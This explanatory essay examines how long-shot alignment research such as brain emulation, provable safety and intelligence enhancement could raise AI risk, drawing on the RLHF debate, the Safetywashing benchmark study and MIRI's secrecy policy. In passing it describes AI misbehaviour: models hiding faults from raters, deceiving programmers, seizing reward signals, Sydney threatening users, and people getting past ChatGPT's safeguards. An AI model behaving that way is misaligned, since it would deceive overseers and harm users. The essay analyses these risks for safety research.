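# How long-shot AI alignment research could raise the risk from AI

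## What long-shot alignment bets are and how they could do harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity at large, intend. Much of it is incremental: researchers test a current system for bad behaviour, change the training and test again, so that each generation is somewhat safer than it would have been. Some people expect this approach to fail once AI becomes far more capable than its makers. They favour long-shot bets, or moonshots, which are research programmes that will probably fail but would remove much of the danger if they worked. Examples include copying a human brain into software, proving mathematically that an AI system is safe, and raising human intelligence.

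Critics argue that besides using up money and years of work, a failed long shot can raise the risk from AI for everyone, because others use the resulting methods and knowledge for their own purposes. Some of these critics are as pessimistic about AI as the people they criticise. Direct evidence is scarce, and most of the case rests on argument and analogy.

### Alignment, AGI and capabilities research

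The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the emphasis at present is usually on behaviour. But people use the word for different aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one usage in which a system counts as aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. Aligning a system then means making it better at tasks, so alignment research is no longer distinct from capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not it makes them safer.

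Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is far more capable than that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, summarises the argument that such systems could be dangerous. Developers find it hard to specify a goal that matches exactly what they mean. Even if the specification is correct, training may instil a different goal, such as gaining control of the reward signal. The more intelligent party has a large advantage in a conflict of interests, so a system with the wrong goals and superior intelligence would probably override human interests.

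### Why some expect incremental work to fail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that was among the first to treat alignment as a technical problem, lost confidence in its own research directions in 2020. It now expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, and it calls for a halt to AI development. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This estimate is based on judgement rather than measured frequencies.

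MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the technical reasons. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, but the first serious failure of a system capable enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, so alignment has to work on what he calls the "first critical try". Until then, researchers can safely train and test only weaker systems, and what works on those must carry over to much stronger ones. Some problems may never appear in the weaker systems. For instance, an AI needs considerable ability before it can behave well in order to deceive its programmers. Time is also limited, because other developers keep catching up with the leader. Yudkowsky thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that they lack the time and the chance to retry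 that they would need without one.

John Wentworth drew a research strategy from similar premises in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He reasons that if trial and error is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where trial and error breaks down. It can break down when problems are hidden. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard; the programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they rate highly, similarly fixes some faults and teaches the model to hide others from its raters.

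Wentworth's conclusion assumes that nobody can change whether trial and error will work. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects that what people do before AGI arrives can strongly affect this, and doubts that survival is assured even if trial and error is possible. On that view, incremental work has a value that Wentworth's argument leaves out. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether developers could move by careful steps from an AI that is more or less under control to one that fully accepts correction, though its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. The central question is whether the lethal problems will show up in systems too weak to be lethal. Experiments on today's systems can provide evidence but cannot settle the question, because it concerns systems that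 do not yet exist.

Low-probability bets attract pessimists because they think the ordinary approach will almost certainly end in disaster, so a small chance of rescue looks worth more to them than further improvements to that approach. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* tells donors that MIRI therefore leans towards things nobody else is trying, and that many of these will not work, with "the occasional home run".

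### Three bets

Whole brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think, learn and value as that person does. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the first-named author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has a plan that he says might achieve this before 2040 "given unlimited funding". Specialists debate the plan with him in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* reports that 60 experts met in Berkeley in May 2024 to discuss brain emulation and neurotechnology as aids to alignment. Success would produce alignment researchers who think at the speed of a computer and start with human values.

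Provable safety aims for a machine-checkable mathematical guarantee that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version guaranteed safe AI and would derive the guarantee from a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to controllable AGI. If provable safety worked, people could use a powerful system without trusting it, because a machine cannot prove a false statement, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof takes little computation.

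Human intelligence enhancement means raising the intelligence of living people or of future children, for example by embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support it in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website of their 2025 book. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on it, defends it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). If it succeeds, the enhanced people might solve alignment at the first attempt, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares consider far beyond today's researchers.

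Some of these proponents don't regard their programme as a long shot. Dalrymple and colleagues describe theirs as promising, and in 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected provable safety to become technically feasible soon. In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers it likely that people will be able to emulate brains this century, unless other forms of AI come first. That condition is much of the reason emulation is a long shot, because it would have to arrive before AGI to protect people from it.

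A successful bet might also reduce risk less than expected. Emulations could be less capable than other kinds of AI, so developers might build those too. 80,000 Hours points out that the world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough unless developers around the world adopt it.

### Why failure need not be harmless

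One standard for judging such programmes is differential progress, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. EA Forum's *Differential progress* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology. He reasoned that the order in which technologies arrive matters because some reduce risk and others increase it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explore when and how anyone could steer technology in this way.

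By this standard, a project can produce real advances in safety and still do harm if it also advances something dangerous. It may do harm even if it advances safety more. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI is ten years away and a reliable method of aligning it is twenty. A project brings the method forward by five years and AGI by two. The gap shrinks from ten years to seven, but AGI still comes first, and it now comes in eight years. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes an objection of this form among reasons to think his own cause might backfire, many of which he does not believe.

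The harm from a failed bet can also depend on how far the project got. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that solving nearly all of the problems on the way to an emulation would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. Its author disclaims expertise in neuroscience, and the percentages are not meant literally, but the point applies to other projects too. A project that stalls after getting most of the way leaves much more for others to misuse than one that stalls in its first year.

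### Four routes to harm

Long-shot research could make AGI arrive sooner through capability leakage, the use of safety-motivated results to make AI more capable. The essay on brain emulation argues that researchers would have to learn to emulate parts of the brain first, and that AI developers would use those parts. 80,000 Hours has a similar worry about neuromorphic AI, which copies principles from the brain but isn't a copy of anyone's brain. Provable safety carries some of this risk too. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on AI to discover algorithms, write code and find the proofs, so their programme gives people a safety motive for building more capable AI. Faster progress would leave less time for alignment research and regulation.

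False assurance is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence or proof supports. A safety proof depends on a specification and a model of the world, either of which may be wrong. A company or regulator that takes the proof as a guarantee of how the system will behave in the real world may approve a system it would otherwise have held back. Incremental work can also give false assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. False assurance is therefore an objection to long shots in particular only if they would mislead people more than the testing they already rely on, or would persuade them to take larger risks.

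Enhancing human intelligence could add capable people to AI development. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes the technology would be open to everyone, because he thinks choosing recipients by their morals would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Some recipients would then work on AGI.

The last way long shots could do harm is by drawing researchers away from incremental safety work. The field was small in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro cited an estimate that one AI researcher in a thousand worked on safety. The amount of harm depends on what the lost work would have achieved. If incremental work would have been enough, or nearly enough, losing those researchers could do more harm than any of the other effects. If it was bound to fail, as MIRI's leadership believes, losing them does almost no harm.

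### Setting the benefit against the side effects

One piece of arithmetic covers all three bets:

net effect = (chance of success × benefit if it succeeds) − harm done on the way

The programme does the harm whether or not it succeeds. Benefit and harm are both measured in percentage points of risk, compared with a world where nobody runs the programme and its researchers do whatever they would otherwise have done. Benson-Tilsen uses a looser version of this comparison, in which an intervention is good, to a first approximation, if it changes the speeds of all the processes it affects in a way that is good on net.

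Suppose a research programme has a 2% chance of success, and success would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%. The expected reduction in risk is 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points. If the programme's side effects add 0.6 points to the risk whether or not it succeeds, perhaps because some of its early results help AI developers, its expected net effect is zero. It has a 98% chance of failing and raising the risk by 0.6 points, and a 2% chance of succeeding and lowering the risk by 29.4 points. With a 1% chance of success, the programme would raise the risk by 0.3 points on average, and with a 4% chance it would lower the risk by 0.6 points.

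These numbers, like all others of the kind, are illustrations. Nobody has measured the chance of success, the benefit or the harm for any of the three bets. But the example shows that a small side effect can decide whether a bet does more harm than good. Here, a 0.6-point increase in the risk of catastrophe cancels a possible benefit fifty times its size, and no one could detect a change that small in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

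The chance of success and the harm are also probably linked. If harm comes mainly from partial results, the 0.6 points might be a 30% chance of getting far enough to leak something important, multiplied by the 2 points of risk a leak would add. Choosing a more talented team would raise both the chance of success and the chance of a leak. Whether that team is a better bet depends on which rises faster. 80,000 Hours gives a similar condition, without figures, for work on brain emulation, which it says could be extremely valuable if the danger from other forms of AI is high and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first.

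## How safety research ends up advancing AI

Safety research can speed up AI in this way only if three things happen. First, safety researchers have to learn something new about how intelligence works or how to get useful behaviour out of a machine. Second, the result has to reach people outside the project. Third, capabilities researchers have to put it to a use they would not have found as soon on their own.

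Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, thinks nobody can understand AGI well enough to align it without also learning new things about how to build it. A group could keep what it learned secret, but he thinks alignment is too hard for one isolated group to solve.

Results spread through publication and through people who change jobs and take their methods with them. Sometimes learning that something can be done is enough to show others where to look, even if they never see the details. Benson-Tilsen expects capabilities researchers to get more out of these results than the safety researchers who found them, since capabilities researchers already have the tools and it is their job to find applications. There are also far more capabilities researchers.

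In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early alignment work, expects safety research to account for a small part of all capabilities progress, because few people do it, they are not trying to speed AI up, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field. But safety research may contribute little on average and still produce an occasional result that advances capabilities a great deal.

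### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most debated precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rating-based training that Wentworth distrusts. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 and saw it as a first step. Most researchers he had talked to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the harder problems that would follow, such as a model that misleads its raters. He wanted a basic working version that people could study and improve. The first project succeeded, a version for language models followed in 2019, and colleagues later used the method in OpenAI's products.

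Training with human feedback also spread as researchers changed jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for training language models with human feedback, moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in a paper Irving co-wrote. Few people doubt that a safety-motivated method became a standard part of building commercial AI, but there is disagreement about how much it sped up AI progress.

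OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Habryka thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, that few people had noticed, and that ChatGPT made it easy for anyone to use. He believed OpenAI could have succeeded about as well by instead training the model to imitate good example conversations.

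Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI, on RLHF and on early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figures imply at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone. All of these are guesses, and Christiano called his "wild". Habryka also expected regulation to become much harder with Microsoft and Google both racing, a concern that these estimates don't cover.

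Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, is weak evidence about whether chatbots need RLHF, because how Microsoft trained it is a matter of guesswork. Sydney insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had just done the training badly, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

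Christiano has always held that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. Habryka replied that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have done so before ChatGPT, and that much of its staff came from OpenAI. Sparrow complicates both arguments, because a second large laboratory was using RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but one of the people behind Sparrow had brought his experience from OpenAI.

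Christiano also doubts that delay would have helped much. He argues that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have gone on underestimating AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed what it could do. He expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so losing a week in 2018 matters little. He finds it more plausible that safety-motivated people did harm by helping to train large language models at all.

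### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a method makes a model both safer and more useful, an outsider may be unable to tell which of the two has improved. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this problem was among the benchmarks researchers use to track safety. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then compared how the models ranked on capabilities with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings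 are the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. They treated any correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts; used in research on supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors | 88.8% |
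| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
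| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure roughly what RLHF trains for, and more capable models scored higher on them. A company could therefore report progress on "alignment" by building a bigger model. The study doesn't show that research aimed at these benchmarks makes models more capable, because it only compares finished models, and much of the correlation may come from larger models being better at most things. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, which cover sycophancy and power-seeking, safety got worse as capability rose, so work on those problems was not just capabilities research.

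Ren and colleagues also found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would track capability. Even two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, differed widely. One had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, and the other 20.1%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train, so the individual figures are out of date. The difficulty of telling safety from capability by intuition matters more for long shots, which usually have nothing to measure yet.

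### Founders and architectures

Warning about AI can speed it up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what might happen if a single company controlled AGI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to give safety more weight founded Anthropic in 2021. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AGI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

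This is one participant's recollection, and the founders might have gone into AI even without Yudkowsky's writing. Their companies have also hired many safety researchers, which makes the net effect harder to judge. But safety writing can have this influence without leaking any technical results, because anyone who argues that AGI would be dangerous is also arguing that it is possible, and some listeners acted on that possibility.

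Interpretability research, which studies how trained models work inside, has also contributed to new model designs. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and copy what came after it. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues turned this behaviour into a test for state space models, a rival architecture that needs less computation to handle long texts. Existing state space models did badly on it, so the team designed a new layer, H3, that could pass. The resulting model came close to a transformer of similar size at predicting text. In 2023 Dao and Albert Gu used an induction test again when they developed Mamba, a better-known successor.

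In this case, a reader can follow the citations from a safety team's finding to a new architecture, but can't tell from them how long the designers would have needed without that finding. Fu and colleagues also used a test of associative recall, which machine learning researchers had studied for years, and they might have found the same weakness through that test.

### MIRI's secrecy and the logical induction paper

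To keep its safety research from advancing AI, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would release results only after an explicit decision to do so, usually for a specific safety benefit. The research aimed at deconfusion, MIRI's term for finding concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely.

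MIRI used two examples from mathematics to explain why it could not tell whether its own results would be dangerous. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This protects against rounding errors but doesn't make any computation faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI thought its results could be of either kind, and that nobody could foresee what ideas an insight would lead to five or ten years later.

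The policy was also meant to help researchers think more freely. They had caught themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported that this was less of a problem at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, but accepted this because few outsiders seemed to benefit from its papers anyway.

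MIRI's policy of withholding research is poor evidence about whether safety research advances AI, because outsiders can't examine the withheld results. Two years after adopting the policy, MIRI lost confidence in the research. Secrecy may have kept dangerous results from AI developers or useful ones from other alignment researchers, or it may have made no difference because the results were of no use to either group.

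MIRI did publish an earlier paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and to improve those probabilities over time. In its 2018 announcement, MIRI said that machine learning researchers were not using the theory and that it had never intended them to.

About a decade after *Logical Induction* came out, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes brought it up in the comments under an essay on brain emulation by Benson-Tilsen, who had co-written the paper. Byrnes had argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that mapping the connections between neurons would help alignment more than capabilities. He said that a rule against publishing anything with even the faintest chance of speeding up AI would rule out all alignment work, and that *Logical Induction*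 clearly broke such a rule. Benson-Tilsen agreed. He now thinks MIRI probably should not have published the paper, though he did not think so at the time, and he added that his own part in it had not been decisive. Neither man named an AI system that uses the result. Benson-Tilsen now thinks the risk was too high, but that doesn't show that the paper did any harm.

### Whether AGI needs the result anyway

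Byrnes wants researchers to give "high but not infinite" weight to the harm of speeding up AI. To decide whether to publish a result, he asks whether people would have to find it before they could build AGI. If so, somebody will find and publish it before AGI arrives, and alignment researchers will have it in time even if they don't work on it now. Publishing it early then mostly brings AGI closer. He has complained for years about colleagues who notice that a result is necessary for alignment and publish it without asking whether it is also necessary for building AGI.

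Other results matter only for making AGI safe. Researchers can build AGI without them, so these results may never appear unless safety researchers look for them. Byrnes gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a system learns to earn as much reward as possible. To build AGI this way, researchers need to know how to make a system good at earning reward, but they don't need to know which reward would give it decent motives. He says nearly everyone in the field ignores that second question because answering it usually doesn't help at all with capabilities.

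His test weakens Christiano's defence of RLHF. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano did less harm by developing it early, but also less good, because alignment researchers would have had the method before AGI in either case. The remaining benefit is a head start on the next problems, which Christiano does claim, along with practical experience of turning alignment ideas into working systems. But he concedes that most of the follow-up work went badly with models like GPT-3. He had expected ideas such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He says researchers could have waited for the larger models and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small ones.

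Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can apply a test like this reliably enough to act on it. Many people have said their work would speed up AI a little and make it much safer, and he thinks the results were bad. Grantmakers did not foresee this and funded some of the most harmful work. He compares them to a used-car buyer who should shop elsewhere because he can't tell which car on the lot is a good deal, even though one probably is. Byrnes called this an overreaction. He thinks people still have to examine each argument, just as they shouldn't dismiss every warning of catastrophe because earlier prophecies failed. Benson-Tilsen thought that dismissing such warnings was a fairly rational place to start, and that a bad record should still count for a lot even after someone has looked into the details.

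Byrnes provides some of the best support for Benson-Tilsen here. He described a researcher who left academic capabilities work for an alignment training programme, then went back to the same kind of work at a non-profit that is nominally about AGI safety. Byrnes believes the man is sincere but thinks his work has no safety benefit at all. He added that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to invent a more powerful kind of AI presents the work as good for safety. If researchers misjudge their own projects this badly, a funder who knows less about them is unlikely to do better. The test may still be useful for rejecting projects. A funder who can see that a project's result is needed for AGI has a reason not to fund it, even if they can't be sure about the projects that seem to pass.

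Benson-Tilsen's other objection would hold even for a perfect judge. He granted that Byrnes's work on reward sounded safe, but predicted that it would fail partly for that reason. To stay safe, the work has to avoid the core of how intelligence works, so it probably won't explain reflective stability, meaning whether a mind keeps its values when it examines and changes itself. Byrnes replied that this asks too much, since people hand the world to the next generation without proving that its values will never change. He would be content to give an AI a good disposition in the same sense. Benson-Tilsen thinks the comparison fails because we can expect children to share our values as fellow humans, but can't expect the same of a mind built from scratch.

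This stems from a disagreement about how long AGI can be delayed. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. He said, using numbers meant only as an illustration, that he would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thinks such a pause is extremely unlikely because it would have to restrain basic research worldwide. He therefore values a small delay less, and a small advance in alignment more, than Benson-Tilsen does.

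### From these precedents to long shots

RLHF and the work on induction heads concerned the kind of AI that companies were already building, so developers could use them almost at once. Long shots, such as a theory of idealised reasoning or a model of a single neuron, would need much more work before they improved a product. *Logical Induction* is the precedent that most resembles a long shot, and nobody in the dispute points to a product it has improved.

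On the other hand, the best defence of RLHF is weaker for long shots. Christiano can argue that others would soon have done the same thing, but a team that picks a project because nobody else is trying it, as MIRI prefers to, can't say this with much confidence. If its results help AI developers, they may bring forward an advance that would otherwise have taken many more years. Benson-Tilsen warns in the essay on brain emulation that an insightful team attempting what others don't believe in might get surprisingly far without finishing. So long shots may be less likely than mainstream work to advance AI, but may do more damage if they do.

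We can't tell from the precedents how these two differences balance, because nobody can rerun the years after 2017 without RLHF. Christiano and Habryka agree on most of the events, but their estimates of the delay its absence would have caused still differ several-fold. Even if we knew the exact delay, we wouldn't know whether the risk went up, since that also depends on what alignment researchers learned from having the method early. The known cases also can't be used to estimate how often safety research advances AI, because people retell the stories of safety results that became famous in AI development, and hardly anyone keeps a list of those that developers ignored.

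## Why brain emulation research could produce dangerous AI first

Whole brain emulation attracts people who worry about alignment because an emulated person would start with human values, so nobody would have to program or train those values into a machine. 80,000 Hours gives two more reasons. People have long experience of human minds, so they may understand an emulation better than other kinds of AI. They would also get some warning before the first human emulation, because researchers are very likely to emulate simple animals first, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. The Foresight Institute hopes that work on emulation will also teach researchers enough about human nature to help them align other AI.

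A finished emulation would still carry risks. People can be selfish and cruel, and an emulated person might not keep the same motives in such a strange environment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, argues that an emulation probably wouldn't be easier to trust than other AI, because developers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it far more. Benson-Tilsen opposes emulation research because of what researchers would produce along the way, but he thinks a faithful emulation would probably be worth the risk, given the danger from AGI.

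### How the objection developed

The idea that emulation might be safe to have but dangerous to pursue took some years to emerge. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority believed that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

After the 2011 summit, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, held a two-day workshop, and Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report. The participants considered whether anyone should speed up the technologies that emulation needs. They had little hope for the alternative, AI designed from scratch. The report gives a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if that came first. Even so, their best guess was that people should not speed up emulation, mainly because they thought this work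 would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence closer and that an earlier arrival made a good outcome less likely. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how they collected these opinions, so the 14% reflects only what one group believed in 2011.

The report also expected neuromorphic AI to come before emulation. Evolution shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those parts well before the whole. The need for models of neurons before emulating a brain isn't enough by itself to show that neuromorphic AI will come first, because a model of a neuron is no more an intelligent machine than a transistor is.

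In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which researchers make the necessary discoveries. In general they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They were considering the dangers of emulations themselves, such as what would happen if attackers could easily steal the computing time that emulations run on. Participants in the 2011 workshop were more concerned with how hurrying emulation would affect other AI. Both views could be right, since an early emulation may be safer than a late one even if the effort to get it early makes other AI more dangerous.

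Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on the book, Bostrom says that emulation needs scanning, computer hardware and models of the brain, and that the order in which these arrive affects how much warning people get. 80,000 Hours reports that he also argued that neuromorphic AI is less safe than other forms of AI. Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying a person, so it lacks that person's values. It may also be messier than an AI designed from scratch, which would make it harder to align.

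Bostrom also worried about two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to more capable AI. Emulation would reduce the total risk only if emulated people reduced the risk from the later AI by more than their own arrival added.

### The argument from partial emulations

Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay turns these worries into a general argument about what comes first. It starts from the observation that some features of brains are much harder to copy than others. Brains differ in size between species, and some regions are easier to reach than others. Electrical signals take milliseconds, while changes in which genes a cell uses can alter its behaviour over hours. Every scanning method sacrifices some strengths for others, such as fine detail, speed, whole-brain coverage or low cost.

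Researchers will therefore get some features right long before others. Benson-Tilsen expects noisy, expensive and incomplete results at first, and then slowly better ones. He thinks it very unlikely that a team would spend 95% of its project building a scanner, have no brain data in that time, and then capture a complete brain all at once.

Researchers will therefore be able to reproduce some of what makes brains capable before they can reproduce a person. Benson-Tilsen calls the results partial brain emulations, and he also uses the term for the tools and knowledge needed to build them. A partial emulation could be something that doesn't talk or think, such as a simulation of a single neuron that stays accurate over a long time.

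The next premise is that AI developers could use these parts, which might reach them through publications or departing staff, as other safety research can. Benson-Tilsen argues that if a project's partial results aren't powerful, the project hasn't got very far, and if they are, AI developers will want them and will be better equipped to exploit them. He has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and he thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to have much worth taking. If he's right, the historical record is weak evidence for or against his prediction.

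He also expects the parts to become more capable faster than they become more human. Nobody can record every cell in a living human brain, so any practical project will have missing data. Researchers could fill the gaps with machine learning, adjusting the unknown parts of the model until the whole performs well. But it is much easier to measure whether a system performs well than whether it works like a human brain. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly becomes less like one because its learning rules came from training and not from a brain. He argues that training it to imitate people wouldn't solve this, because language models imitate people fairly well without working like them internally. Filling each gap this way weakens the case for trusting the emulation and shows AI developers how to combine pieces of a brain with ordinary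 training.

A trustworthy emulation, by contrast, would have to be human in many respects at once, because someone who lacked even one of them might be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen admits that his examples of such gaps are fanciful, and that real cases of people with unusual brains would make the point better. But he doubts that capability and human goodness are so closely connected that a project must get both or neither.

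If all of these premises hold, emulation research starts to do harm once its results become useful to AI developers, and continues to do so until the emulation is nearly complete. Few people dispute that partial results will come before a complete emulation, but it is less clear that they would be useful. The brain's architecture evolved to suit the behaviour of real neurons, and might not improve a system built from artificial neurons that behave very differently. A developer whose system already works might gain little from an accurate model of a biological one.

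### Trying to avoid the dangerous parts

One proposal is to scan brains first and understand them later. Eckersley and Sandberg think this may be safer because there would be more emulations at the start, though they hold this view less firmly than their preference for early emulation. Having the scans ready might also shorten the dangerous period after somebody works out how neurons learn, because researchers could quickly build a whole emulation, leaving AI developers less time to use the discovery on its own. Benson-Tilsen accepts a version of this argument. If another group had already worked out the brain's most dangerous algorithms but not yet built a powerful AI with them, an emulation project that filled in the missing wiring would have little dangerous knowledge left to leak.

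Scans alone wouldn't be enough, though. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* explains that an emulation needs both a record of one brain's connections and the rules by which neurons compute and change. Scanning first postpones the discovery of those rules but doesn't make it unnecessary. The scans may also bring that discovery closer. 80,000 Hours thinks the data could easily give researchers new insight into neuroscience. And researchers who spend decades making expensive recordings will look for a use for them in the meantime. They could, for example, train artificial networks to reproduce the recorded activity.

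A stricter version is to copy a brain without understanding it at all. With a scanner that recorded every atom, a team could simulate a complete brain, and publish nothing if the simulation failed. Benson-Tilsen thinks this makes sense in principle but would not work, though he says he gives little argument for that. Byrnes, who defends some brain mapping, argues that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time. A practical copy of a brain therefore has to omit a lot of detail, and its makers have to know which details they can omit.

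Supporters of emulation reply that brains process information at a coarser level than molecules, so a team could ignore most of the chemistry. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees, but the team would still have to find out which chemical changes affect a neuron's behavior, either by studying them or by training a model to compensate for them. Both would produce knowledge that AI developers could use. Researchers can already see every number inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence, so some people expect this knowledge to be of little use. That is a good reason to doubt that a scan would reveal how brains think, but a developer could use a copy without understanding it. A team that can copy a whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can also copy a small piece of one, which a developer could train as part of a larger system.

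A single well-funded project could also try to do all the work in secret. Benson-Tilsen finds this implausible because the work would take many years and, if it succeeded, would produce by far the most complex structure people have ever made. The project would also have to prevent leaks throughout. Secrecy might also add risk. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation with open scientific methods and free software. They think openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but possibly more dangerous if they can't.

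The last way to avoid dangerous knowledge is to emulate the brain without its ability to learn. This assumes that the brain does its important computing with fast electrical signals, while its dangerous algorithms depend on the slower molecular changes by which neurons learn. A project could then copy only the electrical activity. Benson-Tilsen replies that such an emulation might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes. It could not form new concepts or long-term memories, and he expects it to be about as useful as the language models people already have.

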